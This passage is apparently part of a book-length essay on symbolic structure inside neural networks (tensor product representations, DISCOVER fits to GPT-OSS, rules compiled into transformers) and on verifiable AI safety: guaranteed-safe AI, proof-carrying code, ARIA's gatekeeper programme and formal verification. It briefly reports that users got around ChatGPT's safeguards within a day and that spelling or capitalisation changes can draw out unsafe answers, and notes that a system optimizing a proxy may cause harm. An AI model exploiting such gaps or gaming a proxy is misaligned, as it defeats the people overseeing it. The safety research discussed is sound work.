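Smolensky proposed a solution in 1987, the tensor product representation. It treats each word as a filler and each position as a role, and represents both as vectors. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table. The sum of the tables for all the words represents the sentence.

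Suppose the role vectors are (1, 0, 0) for the subject, (0, 1, 0) for the verb and (0, 0, 1) for the object. Each role then gets its own column:

```
cats chase dogs     1  4  3          dogs chase cats     3  4  1
                    2  0  1                              1  0  2
```

The two sentences now have different representations. But nobody expects a trained network to keep such tidy columns, and the method does not need them. Suppose instead that the subject is (1, 1, 0), the verb (0, 1, 1) and the object (1, 0, 1):

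```
cats ⊗ subject      1  1  0
                    2  2  0

chase ⊗ verb        0  4  4
                    0  0  0

dogs ⊗ object       3  0  3
                    1  0  1

sum                 4  5  7
                    3  2  1
```

Each column in the sum mixes numbers from more than one word, but a simple calculation recovers the subject. In each row, the first two numbers are added, the third is subtracted and the result is halved. The top row gives (4 + 5 − 7) / 2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 2 − 1) / 2 = 2, which is the vector for "cats". With the same roles, the table for "dogs chase cats" is 4 7 5 over 3 1 2, and the calculation gives (3, 1), the vector for "dogs". This method gives an exact result as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

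A network's own vectors may have thousands of numbers, so the full formula includes one more step:

representation = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Here f is a filler, r is its role, Σ means adding up the pairs, W is a table of weights that turns the sum into a vector of the right length, and b is a fixed vector that is always added. The resulting numbers usually look patternless, but the formula implies that changing the subject from "cats" to "birds" shifts the vector by exactly the same amount whatever the verb and object are.

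A role corresponds to a slot in one of Minsky's frames, and the filler is the slot's value. Unlike a frame, the formula has no defaults and no conditions on what may fill a role. A frame also stores each slot in its own place in memory, whereas here all the roles can share the same numbers.

### Replacing part of a network with an equation

Smolensky first proposed the formula as a way to design networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., August 2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, tests whether ordinary networks arrive at the formula without being designed to. It uses DISCOVER, a method that McCoy and others introduced in 2019 for smaller networks.

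The researchers first decide which fillers and roles an input contains. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and count how often the rest of the network still gives exactly the right answer.

Their simplest case was a network that reverses lists of up to six letters. One half, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from that vector. The fillers are obviously the letters, but the roles could be any of several things, so the researchers compared five schemes:

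| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 |
| Both directions | second, and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | present | 1 |

The decoder gave the right answer at least 99.98 per cent of the time in each of ten trained copies when the roles counted in both directions. Counting from the right did nearly as well and counting from the left did badly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. The neighbour scheme did worse than counting in both directions despite having about 35 times as many roles, so a good fit takes more than having many adjustable numbers.

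McCoy and colleagues repeated the test on four types of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. The scheme that counted in both directions averaged 97.3 per cent across ten copies in the worst of the twelve combinations and over 99 per cent in the other eleven. The scheme without positions failed on all three tasks, but it worked reasonably well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically. The original order is irrelevant to sorting, and these networks had mostly stopped recording it.

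### Seven language models

A language model produces a vector for every word at each of its many layers, so it is less obvious which vector to examine. McCoy and colleagues chose the full stop, the first point at which a model that reads from left to right has the whole sentence. They studied seven models that anyone can download: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1.

They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector alone, then gave that network the formula's vector instead. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", three roles (subject, verb and object) gave perfect reconstruction. For lists of three to five nouns, 12 roles, which marked each noun's position from both ends of the list, did about as well as the models' own vectors. A scheme with 301 roles, which labelled each noun by the one before it,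 did much worse.

For more complicated sentences, roles that counted words fitted the vectors better than roles taken from grammar, even when the researchers trained the separate network to output a grammatical analysis. At the full stop, these models seem to store mainly word order.

This experiment shows how the models organize information about a sentence, but not that they use it, because the separate network extracted that information.

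### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To close that gap, McCoy and colleagues took the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and had it answer questions from the formula's vectors. They chose six tasks of the kind that symbolic programs traditionally handle:

| Task | Example | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 | over 96% |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters, and all gamblers are painters, so no gamblers are polite agents | 76% |
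| Running code | Predict what a short Python function does to a list of letters | over 96% |
| Active to passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" | 94% |
| Past to present | "The spy helped" becomes "The spy helps" | over 96% |
| Statement to question | "The spy would help" becomes "Would the spy help?" | over 96% |

They replaced the vectors for the whole problem at all 25 layers, but not those for the instructions and worked examples at the start of each prompt, which were the same for every problem.

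The scheme that worked best assumed that each word's vector holds that word and all the words before it. Each role combined two positions, that of the stored word and that of the word whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would hold three pairs:

```
filler     role
The        article of the subject, stored at the verb
spy        noun of the subject, stored at the verb
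helped     verb, stored at the verb
```

With these roles, average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task, with the largest drop in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own word did worse, so the model evidently combines several words in one vector. On the three grammar tasks, a scheme that counted words did almost as well as one that used grammatical positions.

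The score counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-OSS made the same mistakes with the formula's vectors as with its own. This matters most for syllogisms, where the model got about a quarter wrong. The formula also describes only how the model stores the problem, so GPT-OSS still had to compute −11 with its own layers as it wrote the answer.

### Editing one part of a sentence

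If the formula is right, someone should be able to change one word of a stored sentence by arithmetic. In the earlier example, suppose "birds" is (5, 0). To change the subject, subtract the table for "cats ⊗ subject" from the sum and add the table for "birds ⊗ subject":

```
4  5  7       1  1  0       5  5  0       8  9  7
3  2  1   −   2  2  0   +   0  0  0   =   1  0  1
```

The earlier calculation now gives (5, 0) for the subject, and the object is still "dogs".

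McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit like this to GPT-OSS's own vectors, with 100 trials of each. On average, the model's answer changed as predicted 90.3 per cent of the time. Some of the edits replaced a filler, and others moved a filler to a different role:

| Edit | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
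| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |

Moving a relative clause is the most impressive of these, because a verb may have to change with it. If "who helped the doctor" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, the model has to write "help" instead of "helps" when it puts the sentence into the present tense. It usually made this change correctly.

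When the researchers edited only the word's own vector and left those of later words unchanged, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in one vector and to spread information about structure over many.

Because counting words had fitted the grammar tasks so well, the edits might have changed only a word's place in the line. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as these:

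```
The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian.
The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian.
```

Moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth in both sentences. The moves differ grammatically, because the librarian is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a phrase describing the tutor in the other. If edits changed only word order, an edit calculated for one sentence would work equally well on the other. For pairs like this one, the matching edit always worked and the mismatched edit never did. The difference was smaller with relative clauses, where mismatched edits worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time in the worst case. GPT-OSS therefore appears to use grammatical position, along with some word counting.

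Another test directly addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's point. A network might store "scientist as subject" as a single unit unrelated to "scientist as object" or "doctor as subject". If so, the formula could not predict combinations that were missing from the data used to fit it. The researchers left certain pairs out while fitting the formula, then tested it on inputs that contained them. Someone who knew the four words but guessed their positions would get them all right once in 24 attempts on average. The formula did far better than guessing for nearly every network, including GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks, all but arithmetic.

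### What the equation leaves out

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles by hand, which was feasible only because the tasks were short and constructed. A simple symbolic program could solve any of them perfectly. The role scheme for running code had 3,771 roles, and nobody has a list of roles for an ordinary conversation. An earlier version of DISCOVER could form its own roles, but the researchers did not use it here because it would have added more uncertainty. The work on GPT-OSS alone took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on powerful graphics processors, and GPT-OSS is much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

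A good fit also doesn't identify the exact roles a network uses. A formula whose roles encode position from both ends of a sequence can fit a network that encodes position only from the left, because the extra information can go unused. The formula also doesn't explain how a network builds such vectors, since most networks contain no step that computes a tensor product.

Many studies have found that networks handle new combinations badly. In one from 2020, networks trained on sentences that used "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. This is puzzling, because a network that stores words and roles separately should avoid such errors.

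McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may form the structure only for combinations that appeared in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that learns a vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman", is close to its vector for "queen". But word2vec is a table of vectors, and if "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would have been arbitrary.

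### Production rules compiled into a transformer

Smolensky had also approached the question from the opposite direction, by building a network whose symbol processing its designers fully understand. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote production rules and compiled them into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

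A transformer passes information between positions in a text through attention. Each position has a query vector, which represents the information to look for, a key vector, which represents the information the position can supply, and a value vector. Where a query matches a key, the network copies the value from the key's position to the query's. Smolensky and colleagues noticed that this resembles a production rule. Matching the query to the key tests the "if" part, and copying the value carries out the "then" part.

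Their main example was a task that language models often do well, inferring a pattern from one instance and applying it to new material. The model sees "B C V D E" become "D E V B C" and must then transform "F G V J K L" in the same way. The correct answer swaps the parts on either side of V, giving "J K L V F G". Because the letters mean nothing, the network cannot rely on knowledge of English.

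A set of 24 rules first labels every symbol with the part of the prompt and the field it belongs to. In the new string, F and G form field 1, V is a field by itself, and J, K and L form field 2. A second set of seven rules writes the answer. Three of them, simplified, do most of the work:

```
RULE 1   IF    the symbol just before position n in the new string
               is the one just written
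         AND   position n is not the start of a field
         THEN  write the symbol at n

RULE 2   IF    Rule 1 did not apply
         AND   position n in the example's answer starts a field
         AND   the field before it is the one just finished
         THEN  make the field at n the next field

RULE 3   IF    Rule 1 did not apply
         AND   position n in the new string starts the next field
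         THEN  write the symbol at n
```

After writing J, the network applies Rule 1 and writes K, then L. Nothing follows L in the new string, so Rule 1 fails. Field 2 is now finished, and V comes after field 2 in the example's answer, "D E V B C", so Rule 2 makes V the next field and Rule 3 writes V. J follows V in the new string but starts a field, so Rule 1 fails again. Rule 2 moves on to field 1, Rule 3 writes F, and Rule 1 completes the answer with G.

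Each rule becomes one layer of the transformer. Every variable, such as the symbol or the field, has its own block of 96 neurons, and 41 blocks make up a vector of 3,936 numbers. The rules run in a fixed order, and each applies at all the positions where it matches, whereas OPS5 chose one matching rule per cycle.

The network answered all 4,000 test problems correctly, 1,000 from each of four sets. Three of the sets were designed to differ from the usual training material, and trained networks had struggled with them. It also handled simple algebra and logic, but only with some help. Each symbol could appear in just one field of a question, so a formula with several pairs of brackets needed a different kind of bracket for each pair.

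Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their rule language can express any computation. They translated a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into the language, turning each of the machine's instructions into five rules. The network repeats the rules until none applies.

These results concern what a transformer can compute, and the researchers state that the results do not address what training produces. Their transformer also differs slightly from an ordinary one. Its attention accepts only exact matches instead of taking a weighted mixture from many positions, and the model leaves out a component that ordinary transformers have in every layer.

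### Symbol-like steps in a trained model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for symbolic mechanisms in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a model that nobody had programmed with rules. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they identified three kinds of attention head (a unit within a layer that moves information between positions) that work one after another when the model infers abstract patterns.

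An invented prompt shows what each does. Suppose it contains "ko la ko" and "mi ru mi", followed by "ta fe", so that the next syllable should be "ta":

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace the syllables with variables according to how they relate to one another. Both complete examples become A B A.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern in terms of variables. After A B comes A.
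3. In the late layers, retrieval heads look up what the variable stands for in the current case. Here A is "ta", so the model writes "ta".

The compiled rules divide the work in much the same way, since Rule 2 determines which field comes next and Rule 3 retrieves the symbol that fills it. This makes it more plausible that training can produce something like the hand-built design, though Yang and colleagues examined one model and one family of tasks. Their findings concern how a model processes symbols, which DISCOVER does not explain.

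### Eliminated, implemented or approximated

McCoy and colleagues use their results to revisit the three positions of the 1980s. They reject the view that symbols can be eliminated from theories of intelligence, because networks without built-in symbols developed symbolic structure and relied on it. They also reject the view that the networks simply implement a symbol system, since edits worked 90.3 per cent of the time and an exact implementation should respond correctly every time. They favour Smolensky's view of 1988, that the networks are approximately symbolic. (Smolensky is one of the four researchers.)

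The figure of 90.3 per cent is weak evidence that the network approximates a symbolic system rather than implementing one. An edit can fail because the network's symbols are imprecise or because the researchers described them imprecisely. If GPT-OSS used exact roles that differed slightly from the ones the researchers had guessed, some edits would still fail.

McCoy and colleagues' better evidence comes from the complicated sentences. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, the separate network reconstructed 71 per cent of the sentences from the model's own vectors but 96 per cent from the formula's, although it had trained only on the model's own. They infer that the model holds a noisy version of a clean structure and that the formula removes the noise. Alternatively, the full stop's vector may also carry information for other purposes, such as predicting the next word, and the formula may have removed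 it. Either way, the symbolic structure is only part of what the vector contains.

McCoy and colleagues think the part that the formula misses could help networks combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language, which symbolic programs have always handled badly.

Griffiths and colleagues consider what neural networks imply about how people think. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish the problem a thinking system solves from the process it uses to solve it. Logic and grammar may describe the problem well even if nothing in the head applies logical or grammatical rules.

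Psychologists have long cited three abilities as evidence that thought itself is a symbolic process. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences they have never heard, and learn from few examples. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks now do all three to a comparable degree, so these abilities no longer show that the mind works with symbols. They acknowledge that gaps remain, for instance that changes in capitalisation or spelling can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer it would otherwise withhold.

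This argument is strongest if networks reach the same abilities without symbols, which the 2026 results make doubtful. If networks have to develop symbolic structure to handle logic and grammar, people may need it too. Griffiths and colleagues allowed for this, writing that new support for symbolic processes in the mind could come from understanding how networks produce these abilities by implementing symbolic systems. R. Thomas McCoy worked on both papers, so they differ partly because the later one had new evidence.

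Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, take a view closer to elimination, although they expect symbols to remain essential. They suggest that thinking consists of patterns of neural activity and that symbols are mainly tools for communication, which people use to describe and guide that thinking. In brain scans, the English word "house" and the Portuguese "casa" produce nearly the same activity, so most of that activity seems to represent the concept rather than the word. This doesn't show whether the brain binds concepts to roles, as a tensor product would. McCoy and colleagues think DISCOVER could be used to look for such binding in recordings of brain activity, but nobody has yet done so.

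Even if such binding were found in the brain, people and networks might have acquired it in different ways. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns from 10 million to 100 million words of language, while a large language model learns from trillions. Networks trained on a human amount of text have much weaker language skills. Large models also learn from computer code and mathematics, symbolic systems that people had already written down.

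## Whether written-down knowledge is easier to inspect and verify

People can read a formula that describes part of a network. For AI safety, the question is whether reading a system's knowledge helps them find a dangerous error in time, and whether they can prove that no such error exists.

### Reading, tracing and correcting

The argument for written-down knowledge is that people can read each step, trace it to a source and correct it, as a doctor could with Victor Yu's Rule 545 in MYCIN. A language model has no separate entries to trace or correct.

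In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that used rules, programs or ontologies to explain or constrain deep networks. They think rules suit human reasoning better than common explanations such as highlighting the pixels that influenced a decision. But few of the studies tested explanations on people, so there is little evidence that rules improve people's understanding. In 79 of the studies, researchers extracted rules from a trained network. Such rules can give different results from the network they imitate, and someone who approves every rule may still know little about the cases where the two differ.

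XCON's maintainers found that large rule bases are hard to follow. Clancey found with MYCIN that even a readable rule may leave out the reason behind it, which would show when to break the rule.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more demanding use of explicit knowledge. Under its definition, an AI system is "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

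Their main reason is that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

An invented warehouse robot shows how the components fit together:

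```
World model     the robot reacts within half a second
                it brakes at 2 metres per second per second or better
                people move at 2 metres per second at most

Specification   the robot never touches a person while it is moving

Verifier        proves that the control program keeps to 2 metres per second
                and brakes whenever a person is within 6 metres
```

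The robot travels 1 metre before it reacts and 1 metre while braking, which takes 1.5 seconds in all. The world model assumes that a person can cover at most 3 metres in that time. The distance between them therefore shrinks by at most 5 metres, so the specification holds for every route that either could take. But a child running towards the robot at 5 metres per second would collide with it after about 0.9 seconds, while it is still moving. The proof is valid, but the model's assumption about how fast people move is false.

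Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, from which these are examples:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | English text that an AI system interprets | Formal rules for a limited property | Everything people might want, in every context |
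| Verifier | Informal tests | Tests with a known bound on what they have missed | A proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and one step per second, that lower bound falls to 37 per cent in under three hours, so allowing for errors may leave little of the guarantee.

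They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker because the picture could be an unreadable network, which is near the bottom of their own scale. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or readability. They propose describing a set of possible behaviours and proving the specification for all of them, just as the robot's world model covers every speed up to 2 metres per second. But allowing for people who run at 5 metres per second would mean braking at 9.5 metres, and the robot might hardly move in a busy warehouse.

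Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one the assumptions are written down. For self-driving cars, they suggest monitors that check the assumptions during the journey and switch to a backup system if an assumption fails.

Specifications get harder to write as the task gets broader. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimizes the substitute hard enough may satisfy it and still cause harm. Another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a diagnostic system, would need a model of the human body and its diseases. MYCIN's team had trouble collecting rules for even a few kinds of infection. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of the world model, leaving experts to check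 it.

### Turning networks into proved code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed leaving the neural network out of the finished product. Networks learn well because a small change to a weight makes a small change in the error, so training can improve them step by step. After training, they argued, ordinary code could do the same job just as fast. They would let a network discover a method, use AI tools to extract it, and rewrite it as "proof-carrying code", a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. AI could write the code and the proof but not the program that checks the proof, and people would control the specification. Secure hardware would refuse to run code without a valid proof.

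The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One checker for the Metamath proof language is only 300 lines of Python. Splitting a proof into parts also makes the search much easier. If a proof is a string of 40 binary digits, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, but if each half can be searched separately, there are only about 2 million in total.

Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety the only path to controllable AI, arguing that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is correct in principle for a computer with a finite number of states, but the proof might be too long for anyone to find. A proof also applies only to the machine as modeled. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware.

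Extracting the method from the network is the least developed part. DISCOVER's equations capture how GPT-OSS stores short sentences, but not how it computes its answers. Many of a language model's skills also have no formal specification. For example, nobody can define in logic what makes a translation good, although someone could prove that a translation program never connects to the internet.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, put more weight on having language models write verified code directly, which he called "vericoding". The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. He conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people can extract.

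### What people had built by late 2026

Dalrymple led a British attempt to put these ideas into practice. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to show that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled the plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon be able to do it. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Nora Ammann, moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and ends in 2027.

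According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one project team modelling the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry. Mathematical world models, like the expert systems of the 1980s, need knowledge engineers to gather what people in a field know.

Verified software has advanced much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Programmers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries, which feed in large numbers of unusual inputs to see if anything crashes. The project turned the tests into specifications that cover every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope,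 which matches the three components:

```
World model     a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux
Specification   each of 239 test programs exits normally for any input under
                64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion
Verifier        Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean
```

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

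These proofs do not show that the libraries give the right answers. A compression library that returned the wrong file without crashing would pass. Claude also proved that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, follows its published standard, which was possible because people had already written a precise standard. An old program can also serve as the specification for a new one. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an AI agent from the company Harmonic proved that a faster version of an arithmetic library was equivalent to the original.

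Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specification and modelling. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such services, but the 123 libraries support their conclusion. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had an AI model formalise some software in Lean, which led to 16 fixes. The bugs were real, but a proof about a Lean model applies to the software only if the Lean model matches it. The proofs for the 123 libraries avoid part of this problem because they concern the compiled code itself.

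All these guarantees apply to ordinary programs, including programs that AI wrote or checked. None of them covers the behaviour of a language model.

### What a readable name shows

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned that programmers mislead themselves with the names they choose. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

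His test is easy to apply to a small invented rule base:

```
RULE 1   IF    the patient has a stiff neck
         AND   the patient has a fever
         THEN  the patient may have meningitis

RULE 2   IF    the patient may have meningitis
         AND   the patient can take penicillin
         THEN  give penicillin
```

Here are the same rules with every symbol renamed:

```
RULE 1   IF  G1  AND  G2   THEN  G3
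RULE 2   IF  G3  AND  G4   THEN  G5
```

The program behaves exactly as before and concludes G5 from G1, G2 and G4. But the rules could now equally describe a boiler whose pressure is rising (G1) and whose valve is stuck (G2), so that it may burst (G3). If the fuel line has a cut-off (G4), the program closes it (G5). A reader can still see that G5 depends on G4, and a solver could still find contradictions, but nothing in the rules shows that G2 means a fever.

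John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, extends this point in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which wets the pavement and makes it slippery. With different labels, the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep and then the next day's work. He argues that interpreting a system means connecting its internal parts to things in the world, which labels don't do, and that checking whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking a neuron. He suggests that neural networks are safer in one way, because nobody can mistake them for something they understand.

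One reviewer of the post thought its title was too strong. A system that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but the difference hardly matters once both have billions.

Wentworth also undervalues labels that users see. MYCIN printed its labels in questions, which doctors could answer because they knew what words like "fever" meant. If the programmers had used arbitrary names in the questions too, nobody could have answered "Does the patient have G2?" A tester who sees the label "fever" also knows to check with a thermometer, whereas someone studying an unlabelled neuron first has to guess what it might represent.

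His argument is much stronger when a neural network, rather than a person, supplies the values a rule uses. A network with a reasoning shortcut can label pedestrians as red lights, and the rule that uses those labels will still be readable.

### Language-like stores of vectors

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed something between hand-written logic and opaque weights in 2021. He expected networks to keep much of their knowledge in an external store, in a form he called quasilinguistic neural representations. A sentence consists of words joined by grammar. Drexler replaced the words with vectors, which can capture things that are hard to describe, such as the exact look of a face, and replaced the grammar with a network of links:

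```
[vector: Pip]  -- member of -->  [vector: a penguin colony]
[vector: Pip]  -- looks like -->  [vector: Pip's face]
```

A neural network would find entries in a shared store by similarity, combine them and write new ones, so nobody would have to write rules by hand. If each entry covers a separate fact, people could find and change one much as they edit a statement, and the change would reach every system that uses the store.

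In Drexler's worst plausible case, people could tell that an entry in a store of vectors was about stars and not molecules, but not what it claimed. That would help an investigator find which entries a system had used, but a safety reviewer also needs to know whether they are true. The successful edits to GPT-OSS's vectors give Drexler's idea some support, though only for short artificial problems. Many retrieval systems already store ordinary text, which anyone can read and correct, so a store of vectors would have to perform much better to justify losing that.

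### Readable steps, true premises and guarantees

Whether someone can follow a system's reasoning, whether its premises are true, and whether a proof guarantees its behaviour are separate questions, and the answers often differ:

| Example | Can a person follow the steps? | Are the premises true? | Is there a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN's Rule 545 | Yes | Depends on Yu's judgement | No |
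| A generated fact that Pope Francis is alive | Yes | No | No |
| The robot's proof, with a child in the warehouse | Yes | No | Only in a world without running children |
| Claude's proofs about 123 libraries | No, at 180 million lines | Yes, if the processor model is right | Yes, within that model |

Writing knowledge down explicitly makes a system's steps readable while the system is small. It also gives a checker the exact statements it needs to guarantee results, but the guarantee covers only what the model describes. Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, as long as people can trust Rocq and understand the specification.

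Writing premises down lets someone with the relevant experience find a false one, though it doesn't make any of them true. For example, the robot's world model has three lines, and a warehouse manager who has seen children run between the shelves could object to the third without using any mathematics.
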